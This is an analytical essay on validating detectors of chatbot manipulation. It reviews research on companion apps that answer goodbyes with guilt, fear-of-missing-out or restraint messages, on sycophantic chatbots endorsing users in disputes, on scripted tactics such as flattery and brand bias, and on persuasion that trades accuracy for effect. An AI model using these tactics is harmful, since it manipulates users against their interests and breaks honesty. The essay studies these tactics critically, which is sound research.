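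Researchers should choose these checks before they see the results, and they should run a second study to confirm any strong response found in one group. *When More of a Good Thing Is Better*, a paper in the psychotherapy debate, argues that a null correlation isn't evidence that a technique is unimportant. The same is true of manipulative tactics, but a null correlation isn't evidence that a tactic works either, and a detector's developer can't cite confounding as evidence that the flagged messages work.

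## What happens when researchers assign the tactic at random?

If a chatbot appeals to guilt mainly when users resist, guilt can look useless even if every appeal works. Researchers can prevent this by randomly assigning users to receive either a guilt trip or a plain reply. Stubborn people, lonely people and anyone else who might react differently then end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. Any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the difference in the replies.

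Even with random assignment, the replies the two groups receive may differ in more than the tactic. If the guilt trip ends with a question and the plain reply doesn't, the experiment can't separate the effect of guilt from the effect of asking a question. An experiment that randomly assigns warnings about tactics, rather than the tactics themselves, measures the effect of the warnings and may reveal little about the tactics.

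### Goodbyes on companion apps

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and most earn more when people keep chatting. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how these chatbots reply when a user says goodbye. Users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

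To collect replies, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sent a stock goodbye. After 200 goodbyes on each app, two of the authors read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

- Premature exit: the reply suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
- Fear of missing out: it hints at something the user will get by staying.
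- Emotional neglect: it implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot.
- Emotional pressure to respond: it presses the user with questions.
- Ignoring the goodbye: it carries on as if the user hadn't sent one.
- Restraint: it implies that the user can't leave without permission, sometimes by describing a physical grab.

On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies contained at least one tactic, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none, so the rate for all 1,200 replies is about 31%.

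The two coders agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of at least 0.91 on every app. Their task was easier than the one Google DeepMind's judge faced, because all the replies came at the same point in a conversation and the coders had written the categories after reading the same material.

### What kept people chatting

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on people, leaving out the rare tactic of ignoring the goodbye. In the first experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. The researchers told them to send a goodbye, and Jessie answered with one of six fixed replies, chosen at random. Participants could then end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. They didn't know they would get extra pay for staying.

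The first two columns below come from that experiment. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which other people read a goodbye and the reply to it, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed (seconds) | Further messages | Intention to quit (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
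| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

All five tactics kept people in the chat significantly longer than the neutral reply did. The most effective was fear of missing out, where Jessie said there was "one more thing" to tell the user before they left. People who got this reply sent 14 times as many messages afterward as people who got the neutral reply. This is the paper's headline figure, and it is so large partly because the neutral group sent almost no messages.

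A second experiment, with a nationally representative sample of 1,160 Americans, tested the same reply after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The reply worked again, and the length of the chat made no detectable difference.

To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked how angry, curious, guilty and entertained they had felt just after Jessie's reply. They ran a mediation analysis, which checks whether a tactic raised a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling stayed longer. Curiosity explained part of the effect of fear of missing out. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words for every tactic, but none of the extra time, which fits people sending a quick, angry reply and leaving. Enjoyment explained none of the effects.

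Guilt didn't explain why people stayed either, even when Jessie claimed to exist solely for the user and begged them to stay. A detector could correctly label that reply as an appeal to guilt, and the reply could keep people chatting, even if they stayed for some other reason.

The mediation results are weaker evidence than the main ones because the researchers assigned replies at random but couldn't assign feelings. Participants also rated their feelings after chatting, so someone who had stayed for several minutes may have inferred that they had been curious.

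The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. About 75% of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Much of the engagement in the table therefore came from people who were still trying to leave. Everyone in the fear-of-missing-out group showed curiosity, typically by asking what Jessie wanted to say. After the restraint reply, about a third reacted negatively, and one asked whether Jessie was threatening them.

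It is less clear that manipulation kept them there. The neutral reply wished the user a calm and peaceful day, which leaves nothing to answer. The fear-of-missing-out reply promised another message, which the user had to write something to receive. An honest reply such as "Do you want that recipe before you go?" might also hold people for a minute. Giving one group such a reply would have helped separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of leaving a conversation open. The researchers tested each tactic with a single message, so the table ranks five messages rather than five tactics. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may have been happy to stay.

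Still, these experiments are good evidence that messages a detector would flag can change what people do. In the public-policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, a large increase in flagged replies made little difference to beliefs, but it takes much less to get someone to answer a message than to change their mind about Medicaid. Jessie's reply also arrived just as people were deciding whether to leave, whereas the chatbots in the policy experiments spread their tactics across a whole conversation.

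### The most effective tactic annoyed people least

In the experiment on intentions to quit, 1,137 participants imagined using a fictional companion app. They rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply. Restraint, emotional neglect and emotional pressure also made them more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others. Premature exit and fear of missing out had no significant effect on either.

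The reply that held people longest did not make them want to quit, although they recognized it as manipulative when asked. A company that removed tactics only after complaints or cancellations would probably keep this one. Emotional neglect held people for the shortest time of the five and was among the most off-putting.

People who had not chatted with Jessie rated the app and predicted their own behaviour after reading two lines of text. De Freitas and colleagues therefore can't show whether anyone who stayed for an extra minute later regretted it or left the app.

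Counting every flag equally also hides differences in how much each tactic affects users. Compared with the neutral reply, fear of missing out added 82 seconds to the time users spent, and emotional neglect added 26. If the five tactics had the same effects on real apps as in the experiment, fear of missing out would account for about 15% of the times the tactics were used but about 30% of the extra time. A score that weighted each tactic by its measured effect would be a better guide to time spent, but the weights would have to come from an experiment.

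### Telling people they were right

Flattery is harder to study than a manipulative goodbye, because it can run through a whole conversation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, looked at chatbots that take the user's side in personal disputes. They call this social sycophancy, and measure it with an AI judge that reads each reply and decides whether it endorses what the user did:

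action endorsement rate = replies that explicitly endorse the user's action ÷ replies that explicitly endorse or reject it

Across 11 language models, replies endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of a set of Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes taken from those Reddit posts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes the chatbot's instructions. One version of the chatbot treated the user's actions as "reasonable,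 justified, and morally acceptable", and the other treated them as the opposite.

Afterwards, participants used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows the effect of the approving version compared with the disapproving one.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
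|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, with replies credited to a human or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own dispute, in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own disputes, perhaps because they already had views about them. Chance is still very unlikely to explain the effect on willingness to repair, which has a 95% interval of −0.75 to −0.22. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those in the disapproving groups apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the approving groups.

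People nevertheless preferred the approving chatbot. After the live chats, they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality than the disapproving chatbot's, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. Developers who relied on user ratings to find harmful flattery would tend to increase it.

People's judgments of who was right depended on which side the reply took. Telling them that a human had written the reply made no significant difference, and neither did a warm, chatty style, so a detector that looked for gushing language would also measure the wrong thing. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, which may be one reason people became less willing to apologise. Detectors that look for listed tactics tend to miss such omissions.

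The main limitation is that nobody received a neutral reply. In the live chats, people rated how right they were at about 4.2 after talking with the disapproving chatbot and about 5.2 after talking with the approving one. That difference could come from flattery raising the ratings, criticism lowering them, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

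It is also unclear who was right in the conflicts people discussed in the live chats. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts and had no independent verdict on them, whereas for the imagined disputes they had the Reddit community's verdict, a debatable standard. The disapproving chatbot in the live chats condemned everyone, so some of the people it made more willing to apologise may have done nothing wrong. The experiment shows that a chatbot's verdict changes how people judge their own conduct, but it can't show how often the change was for the worse.

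### Few people flag the tactics

The endorsement experiments measured how people responded to one kind of reply. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) put five tactics into the same conversations and gave participants a choice after each one. The 150 participants used a GPT-4o chatbot to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation about social media. The chatbot sent each person 28 messages and was instructed to use a tactic in 10 of them. When the two lead authors checked a sample of the messages that were meant to contain a tactic, each found one in 88%.

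The researchers randomized the protection people received, not the tactics, which were the same for everyone. There were five groups of 30 people. One group received no protection. Two groups read a briefing on the tactics beforehand, and one of them also wrote an example. In the last two groups, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked whenever a detector found a tactic, and displayed a question for the user to think about. One group could dismiss the question, while the other had to answer it in writing.

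Participants could flag any message they thought contained a manipulative tactic, but 80% flagged none of the scripted ones. The table shows, across all five groups, how often people flagged four of the tactics and how often they followed the suggestion that came with each.

| Tactic | Messages people flagged | Suggestions people followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: a compliment before the suggestion | 4.0% | 77.0% |
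| Anthropomorphization: claiming human memories or feelings | 14.0% | 73.3% |
| Sneaking: slipping in a topic the user hadn't raised | 2.0% | 68.0% |
| Harmful generation: encouraging something unhealthy or risky | 2.0% | 60.0% |

The 77% acceptance rate doesn't show that flattery was the most powerful tactic, even if it was the hardest to notice. The participants had asked for help with a trip, and the chatbot complimented them and made a suggestion. If 77% would have accepted the suggestion without the compliment, the compliment had no effect on acceptance. If 60% would have, it raised acceptance by 17 percentage points, and if 85% would have, it lowered acceptance by 8 points.

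People also made choices after neutral messages, but the paper doesn't report how often they followed the chatbot's suggestions in those cases. Even those figures would be an imperfect comparison, because the suggestions were different. A better comparison would have been a group whose chatbot made the same suggestions without the tactics, similar to the neutral agent that Sabour and colleagues used.

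High compliance is plausible without any manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a national trial with 6,474 participants in which up to 79% of people followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one 20-minute conversation. That trial used a different task, so it can't serve as the missing baseline, but it shows why 77% compliance alone isn't alarming.

The tactics can't be compared with one another either. For brand bias, the fifth tactic, compliance was 29.3%, but people were choosing between two named options rather than accepting or declining a suggestion. Harmful generation always came last, and the researchers counted the 18% of its choices that went unanswered as refusals. Among people who answered, compliance was about 73%, the same as for anthropomorphization.

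The low rate of flagging may understate how many participants were suspicious. Participants had to click a small icon in the middle of another task, and most had not been told what to look for. When the researchers asked afterwards how present manipulative tactics had been, the groups' average answers were between 3.1 and 3.6 on a seven-point scale. The two briefed groups flagged about 10% of the scripted tactics, compared with 3.7% in the group without protection, though the differences among the groups narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.059).

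### What the warning changed

People who saw the dismissable warning followed 53.7% of the suggestions that came with a tactic, compared with 71.7% in the group without protection. The 95% interval for this 18-point difference, calculated from the paper's standard deviations, is roughly 8 to 28 points.

The clearest result came from a choice between two real hotels in Paris. The chatbot described the more expensive, lower-rated hotel much more warmly. Half of the people without protection chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw the dismissable warning. Participants could look up the price and ratings, so this choice, unlike most of the others, can be judged by a standard that doesn't depend on the chatbot or the researchers' opinion.

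The researchers assigned the warnings at random, so the warnings very likely caused the drop in compliance. That doesn't show that the tactics had caused the compliance in the first place, because a barking dog might make people reluctant to accept any suggestion, including good ones.

The detector's mistakes make this a real concern. In the group with the dismissable warning, it missed an average of 1.3 of the 10 scripted tactics and gave 4.1 warnings on messages that were meant to be neutral. Each person therefore got about 13 warnings, nearly a third of them on messages meant to be neutral. Human coders found tactics in only 2% of the supposedly neutral messages they checked, so most of the warnings on those messages were probably mistakes.

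The researchers could learn more from the neutral choices they have already recorded. If the dog's warning lowered compliance by 18 points after tactics and by 2 points after neutral messages, it helped people tell the two apart. If compliance fell by 18 points after both, the warning only made people distrust the chatbot. A future experiment could also make the dog bark at random to test whether its accuracy matters.

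After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, none of the other three forms of protection differed significantly from no protection. Average compliance in those three groups was between 59% and 63%. With 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to determine reliably whether the dismissable warning worked better than the others, and it doesn't show that making people write an answer weakens a warning.

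The dismissable warning changed people's choices without making them flag more messages or report more manipulation afterwards. Noticing a tactic does not always help, either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

### Changing minds with facts, some of them false

Messages can also change minds when they contain little that a tactic detector would flag. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 people. They compared several possible sources of persuasive power, including model size, tailoring messages to the individual, further training for persuasion, and prompting method.

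Training and prompting mattered most. Training methods made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting methods up to 27%. These are relative increases, so a 27% improvement would raise a 10-point shift in opinion to 12.7 points. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the methods worked by exploiting the models' ability to find information quickly and use it strategically. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that where the methods increased persuasion, they systematically reduced accuracy.

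A hypothetical chatbot argues for charging drivers to enter a city centre. In one reply, it gives figures for traffic, journey times, asthma cases and bus use, along with results from three other cities. The reply doesn't appeal to guilt or fear, set a deadline or blame an out-group. A detector based on Google DeepMind's eight tactics would probably score it zero, even if the chatbot had made up half the figures and the reply changed readers' views more than any other in the conversation.

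If the figures are true and relevant, and readers change their minds after weighing them, the reply has persuaded them rationally. The detector's score of zero is then correct, and a weak correlation between its scores and belief change wouldn't be evidence against the detector.

False figures make the reply harder to classify. Under Noggle's definition, they are manipulative only if they are part of an attempt to mislead, and a chatbot can also produce them by mistake. Whether the reply counts as manipulative may then depend on how the developer trained the chatbot and whether the developer knew that the training made it less accurate. Either way, finding the false figures requires a fact-checker.

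A reply can also bypass someone's reasoning even when all its figures are true. A reader who sees nine statistics in one message is unlikely to check any of them, and may agree because the chatbot seems to know so much. Another reader might study the same statistics and find them convincing. Both readers' opinions could change by the same amount, so the size of the change wouldn't show which of them had reasoned about the evidence.

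The loss of accuracy doesn't prove that the false claims persuaded people. A model pushed to produce many facts may run out of solid ones and add doubtful ones, while the solid ones still account for most of the persuasion. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to replies with the same number of claims, all verified in one group and all unverified in the other. If opinions moved about as far in both groups, the false claims would have added little.

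More recently, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the top performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts. It might have won by arguing better, or by making claims that a careful debater would have avoided. Measuring how far opinions moved can't show which, and counting guilt trips and false deadlines probably can't either.

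## Do detector scores track loneliness, dependence and wellbeing over weeks?

Most of the experiments described so far measured people within minutes of a conversation. Loneliness and dependence can take weeks to develop, so those experiments could miss them. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed people for four weeks and ran automatic classifiers on their conversations. Assigning people to different kinds of chatbot changed how often the classifiers found emotional cues, but made no significant difference to how lonely or dependent people were at the end. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot fared worse, though this may be because people who were already struggling turned to it more.

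### Four weeks with an assigned chatbot

The trial appears in two papers. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports how the participants fared. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analyses the conversations and adds a separate study of ordinary ChatGPT users.

The researchers recruited 2,539 people online, of whom 981 completed the study and received $100. Each participant got a special ChatGPT account and instructions to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They could use it for longer, and for anything else they liked.

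Each person got one of three kinds of chatbot, chosen at random:

- An engaging voice, with instructions to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions.
- A neutral voice, with instructions to be formal and efficient and to keep its emotions in check.
- Text only.

The researchers also randomly assigned each person one of three daily tasks. Some people got personal topics, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, and others got practical ones, such as learning to budget. The rest could talk about whatever they wanted. Combining each chatbot with each task gave nine groups of about 109 people each. The groups differed a little less than the design suggests, because people with a voice account could also type.

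Participants filled in questionnaires on four outcomes:

| Outcome | What the questions cover | Scale | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feeling isolated from other people | 1 to 4 | Before the trial |
| Socialization | Contact with family and friends | 0 to 5 | Before the trial |
| Emotional dependence | Signs such as intense longing and loss of autonomy | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |
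| Problematic use | Signs of addiction, such as preoccupation and withdrawal symptoms | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |

Because measurement of the last two started late, any increase in dependence that the engaging voice caused within days would already be included in the first measurement, and an analysis of later changes alone would miss it.

### Assigned chatbots and chosen hours

On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks, but they also socialized less. We can't tell from either change what effect the chatbot had, because the trial had no group that went without one. Participants might have become less lonely anyway. Phang and colleagues list adding such a group among the changes they would make if they ran the trial again.

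Comparing the assigned groups avoids this problem. In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions on the outcomes.

The original analysis got a different result after controlling for how long people had used the chatbot. As Phang and colleagues summarise it, people with either voice were then less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than people with text. Controlling for usage can create a difference where there is none, because people decide how much to use a chatbot after they find out which one they have.

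In a hypothetical trial, 200 people use a text chatbot and 200 use a voice chatbot, and half of each group is lonely throughout. Neither chatbot affects loneliness, but people find the voice chatbot more fun. Half of the lonely people in the text group become heavy users, and none of the others do. In the voice group, all of the lonely people and half of the others become heavy users.

| Share who are lonely | Text | Voice |
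|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 50 of 50 (100%) | 100 of 150 (67%) |
| Light users | 50 of 150 (33%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| Everyone | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

The voice appears to reduce loneliness among both heavy and light users, although it has no effect. The bottom row gives the right answer because it compares everyone who got the voice with everyone who got text. The published summary doesn't show whether the MIT and OpenAI trial had exactly this problem, but random assignment makes the voice and text groups comparable only when they aren't split by usage.

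"No significant effects" doesn't rule out modest ones. With about 327 people per kind of chatbot, a simple comparison of two kinds has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. Adjusting for starting scores would make somewhat smaller differences detectable. Between two of the nine smaller groups, the difference would have to be about 0.38 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected.

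The trial would be even less likely to detect harm confined to a few people. If the engaging voice raised loneliness by half a standard deviation in one in ten people and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting that reliably would take about 6,300 people in each group.

People who chose to use the chatbot for longer tended to have worse outcomes. Participants were required to use it for at least 140 minutes over the four weeks. Most stayed fairly close to that minimum, while a small group used it far more. By the end, the heaviest users socialized less, and their dependence and problematic use had increased. Across all participants, the correlation between usage time and change in socialization was −0.217, so the two shared about 5% of their variation.

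Participants chose those extra hours themselves. A breakup in the second week might have led someone to talk to ChatGPT more and see fewer friends, without either causing the other. Fang and colleagues controlled for how much people socialized at the start, but that wouldn't account for a later event like this.

The signs of the correlations can be confusing. People who socialized less at the start used the chatbot slightly more (*r* = −0.09), and people who used it more tended to socialize less by the end. Yet people who socialized less at the start tended to improve (*r* = −0.069 between starting socialization and change).

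Phang and colleagues suggest regression to the mean as an explanation. Some people with low scores at the start were having an unusually bad week, and some with high scores were having an unusually good one. Their next scores would probably have been closer to their usual level whatever they did in between. Anyone who gave a chatbot only to lonely people and measured them again a month later could mistake the improvement for a benefit of the chatbot.

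### Mostly emotion, with a little manipulation

Phang and colleagues used 25 classifiers, each a prompt to a language model. Five broad ones check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or possible dependence. If any relevant broad classifier detects such signs, narrower classifiers check for particular cues, such as the chatbot using a pet name like "honey". Otherwise the narrower ones don't run, and the conversation counts as negative for them.

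Most of these classifiers don't test for manipulation. Twelve of the 20 narrower ones analyze only the user's messages, checking whether the user shares problems, seeks support, thanks the chatbot affectionately or expresses a fear of addiction. A lonely person could trigger several of them even while the chatbot gave sensible, honest answers.

The classifier closest to a manipulation detector, "Demands", flags neediness or clinginess in the chatbot's messages. Another flags expressions of desire by the chatbot, and one of its positive examples is begging an upset user to keep talking. Those messages resemble the emotional goodbyes on companion apps. But the classifier also counts "I want to help you with your problem", which most people wouldn't call manipulative. The classifiers for pet names, personal questions and claims of sentience record intimacy or human-like behaviour, which might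 or might not be part of an attempt to influence someone.

Phang and colleagues point out that a chatbot may push a user towards emotional conversations or go along with what the user already wanted. Even someone reading the full conversation can find it hard to tell which happened, and the label would be the same in both cases.

Labels on the user's messages cause a further problem for validation. One classifier is meant to detect people using the chatbot to relieve loneliness. A correlation between its results and a loneliness questionnaire would be decent evidence that it detects lonely users, but would not show whether the chatbot made them lonely. How human the chatbot seems to people may also influence its effects on them. Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* examines this perception as a link between companion chatbots and their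 social effects. A classifier for users who attribute human qualities to the chatbot might detect the perception, but two people can form very different impressions from the same messages.

Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small internal set of examples. They present the results as descriptive statistics about patterns of use and accept that some individual labels will be wrong.

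### The labels moved and the outcomes didn't

The trial gives good evidence that the assigned chatbot and task affected the labels. When people were assigned personal tasks, both their messages and the chatbot's contained more emotional cues. The chatbot's messages also contained more cues with the engaging voice than with the neutral voice, but users' messages showed no matching increase.

The classifiers detected more emotional cues from the chatbot in text than in either voice, even the captivating one. This may be because they work on written words, and a transcript leaves out any warmth the voice conveyed through its tone.

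The assigned groups differed in emotional cues but not detectably in their outcomes. The engaging voice's messages contained more of these cues than the neutral voice's, yet its users were not significantly lonelier or more dependent. Similarly, in the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, a large increase in flagged replies made little difference to beliefs. The voice comparison is weaker evidence against the labels, though, because the chatbot's whole personality changed along with the emotional cues. A small benefit from livelier conversation could have offset a small harm from the cues.

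The trial also compared only two personalities, and both used a voice. Mild affection might make some people dependent, while gushing might put the same people off. An experiment that tested only a cold chatbot and a gushing one could then find no difference. To detect an effect that rises and then falls, researchers would have to assign people to at least three levels of affection and keep each person at the same level for weeks.

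The two papers and the survey of ordinary users produced many comparisons, which provide different kinds of evidence:

| Comparison | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned chatbot or task, and emotional cues | Rates differed between groups | Randomized |
| Assigned chatbot or task, and final outcomes | No significant effects in the revised analysis | Randomized |
| Time spent, and emotional cues | Heavier users had more cues | Correlation |
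| Loneliness and socialization at the start, and emotional cues | Lonelier and less sociable people had more cues | Correlation |
| Dependence and problematic use when first measured, and emotional cues | No similar pattern | Correlation |
| Time spent, and change in socialization | *r* = −0.217 | Correlation |
| Survey answers of about 400 ordinary users, and emotional cues | People who called ChatGPT a friend had more cues | Correlation |

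Phang and colleagues chart the results involving emotional cues as average rates and don't give correlation coefficients, so the strength of these results is hard to compare with that of the usage results.

The analysis of the trial compares the classifier labels with participants' state at the start and with the time they spent. It doesn't compare how often a participant's conversations triggered a classifier with how that participant's loneliness or dependence changed by the end, which would be the most direct test of criterion validity.

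Heavier users had more emotional cues and also did worse, but these two results don't show that people with more cues did worse. The correlation between cues and outcomes has to be calculated directly. If the cues correlated with usage at 0.3 (an invented figure) and usage correlated with the change in socialization at −0.217, the correlation between the cues and the change in socialization could mathematically be anything from nearly −1 to about +0.87.

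The link between usage and cues is also partly a matter of counting. A conversation counts as positive if even one message triggers the classifier, so longer conversations have more chances to produce a label, including a false one. Phang and colleagues therefore tried an adjusted score. For a conversation with *N* messages, of which *m* have a label, it is the chance that a random sample of *K* messages includes at least one with a label:

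adjusted score = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) ÷ C(*N*, *K*)

C(*N*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* messages from *N*. With one labelled message out of 20 and a sample of five, the score is 0.25, whereas the ordinary method would give 1. The adjustment lowered the scores of the heaviest users relative to the others, but heavier users still had more cues, so conversation length explains only part of the pattern.

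### What ordinary users chose

A trial that tells people what to talk about may not reflect how they normally use a chatbot, so Phang and colleagues also ran their classifiers on more than 3 million conversations from ordinary ChatGPT use, without any human reading them. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, the feature for live spoken conversation, and compared a random sample of its users with "power users". The researchers counted anyone who was among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day as a power user, and followed them for the rest of the study.

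On every classifier, power users had more emotional cues in their conversations than the random sample did. But among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most people triggered most of the classifiers rarely or never. The cues were concentrated in the top tenth of users, and a few people had a given cue in more than half of their conversations.

An average over all users would therefore reveal little about the people most likely to be affected. If 1% of users had emotional cues in 60% of their conversations and everyone else had them in 1%, the average rate would be about 1.6%, which a company might consider too low to investigate.

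Comparing voice and text conversations in the logs can also mislead about whether voice makes conversations emotional, because users chose which to use. In an initial set of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers found their cue three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where the researchers assigned voice or text, voice conversations did not clearly contain more cues. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. The trial's topics and personalities differed from ordinary use, which may explain some of the discrepancy, but self-selection seems likely to explain a large part of it.

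A manipulation detector could mislead in the same way. If it finds more flattery in conversations on a companion app than on a general assistant, and the companion app's users are lonelier, they may have been lonelier before they installed the app.

### Calling ChatGPT a friend

In November 2024, 4,076 of the users answered a short survey. The questions included whether they considered ChatGPT a friend, whether they would be upset to lose access to it, and whether using it had changed their desire to interact with other people. The power users answered in broadly the same way as everyone else. They were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority in either group did.

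The researchers could match survey answers with classifier results for about 400 people. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend sought support, expressed affection and attributed human qualities to the chatbot more often in their conversations. This is useful evidence that the classifiers detect something people recognise in themselves.

The survey gives limited support for Phang and colleagues' argument that emotional cues can be useful signals of users' wellbeing. Calling a chatbot a friend isn't a harm, and someone with plenty of human friends might do it. The survey asked people only once, so it can't show whether the cues came before or after the feeling. The respondents were volunteers, and the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although Advanced Voice Mode had at first been available only on phones.

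The logs do track users over time. For each power user with at least 14 days of activity, the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations containing a cue. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but the share rose for a small group of users. That group would be worth studying, but the logs don't show whether the rise came from something in the user's life, such as a bereavement, or from a chatbot that gradually encouraged more intimacy.

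The downward slopes are also hard to interpret because of how people entered the study. The researchers started following power users when they were using the chatbot very heavily, and many would probably have become less active afterwards whatever the chatbot did. If emotional conversations were part of what made that period unusual, they would tend to become less frequent too.

### Who leaves, and who was struggling already

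Long studies lose participants, and 61% of those recruited for the four-week trial were not among the 981 who completed it. Some may have found the daily task tedious. To complete the trial, participants had to fill in all the main surveys, miss no more than three daily surveys in a row, and have at least 10 conversations with their assigned type of chatbot.

Dropout can reverse a result if the chatbot affects who leaves. Suppose 200 people get an affectionate chatbot and 200 get a plain one. The affectionate chatbot makes 40 people feel worse, and the plain one makes 20 feel worse. If 25 of the 40 quit as a result and nobody else leaves, the final survey finds that 15 of the 175 remaining people with the affectionate chatbot feel worse, or 8.6%, compared with 10% of those with the plain one. The more harmful chatbot therefore looks slightly safer. Researchers can partly guard against this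 by reporting how many people left each group and asking those who leave to fill in the final survey anyway.

Distress can also drive use, and an experiment can get around this by encouraging some people to use a chatbot more. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, a five-week exploratory study with 149 participants, similarly encouraged 89 people to use a commercial chatbot for social and emotional conversations, while the other 60 used the internet and AI as usual. It found significant increases in perceived attachment. But this design measures the effect of encouraging emotional use as a whole, so a detector's developer can't learn from it whether people became attached because of flattery, good advice or simply a new habit.

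Weekly measurements let researchers check which change came first. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial reported on their emotional state every week, and their conversations are dated. If clingy messages from the chatbot tended to increase the week before loneliness did, the chatbot would be a more plausible cause than if loneliness rose first. That order still wouldn't prove the chatbot was the cause, because a bad month can affect both the messages and the loneliness. A lonely user can also prompt more intimate replies, which then encourage the user to stay home.

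### Slow outcomes with many causes

Four weeks may be too short for wellbeing to change much, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. They also relied on people's own reports, and someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot may be slow to notice or reluctant to admit it.

Researchers can observe behaviour sooner than effects on wellbeing. In the national trial of chatbot advice mentioned earlier, up to 79% of participants followed the chatbot's recommendations. Researchers can find out within weeks whether someone took advice to leave a job, but they may need a year to find out whether leaving was a good idea. By then that person may have moved house, fallen in love or been ill, and each of these probably affects wellbeing more than one conversation did. Random assignment makes such events about equally common in both groups, but they still add a lot of variation, so the study needs many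 more people to detect the chatbot's effect.

This is why researchers look for a surrogate, an early measure to use in place of the slow outcome. Dependence after a month might serve for wellbeing after a year, and a detector's score might serve for dependence, but each link needs its own evidence. Phang and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about the link between scores and dependence. People with more emotional cues were lonelier and less sociable at the start of the trial, but there was no similar pattern for dependence or problematic use, the two outcomes most directly about the chatbot.

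## What study would give a detector criterion validity?

The most direct study would test whether removing flagged tactics changes users' choices. Each time the detector flagged a reply, researchers would randomly give half the users the original and the other half a rewrite with the same information but without the tactic. If the two groups' choices differed more for replies with higher scores, the score would be tracking the effects of the messages, which a correlation in chat logs can't establish.

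None of the experiments described so far did this. Poonsiriwong and colleagues came closest, but they randomized warnings about flagged messages rather than the messages themselves. They offer their setup as a reusable testbed, in which each scripted tactic is linked to a decision the user has to make. Replacing the barking-dog warning with a silent rewrite of the flagged messages would bring it close to the study needed here.

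### What to settle before collecting data

A validation study tests a particular claim, so researchers have to write the claim down first. "The detector measures manipulation" is too vague to test. For the bank, a testable claim might be that, when British customers ask this chatbot about savings, the tactics flagged in higher-scoring replies lead more of them to choose an account that is worse for them than another on offer. This claim compares replies from one chatbot. To show that high-scoring chatbots mislead more customers than low-scoring ones, researchers would have to compare many chatbots.

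The rest of the protocol follows from the claim.

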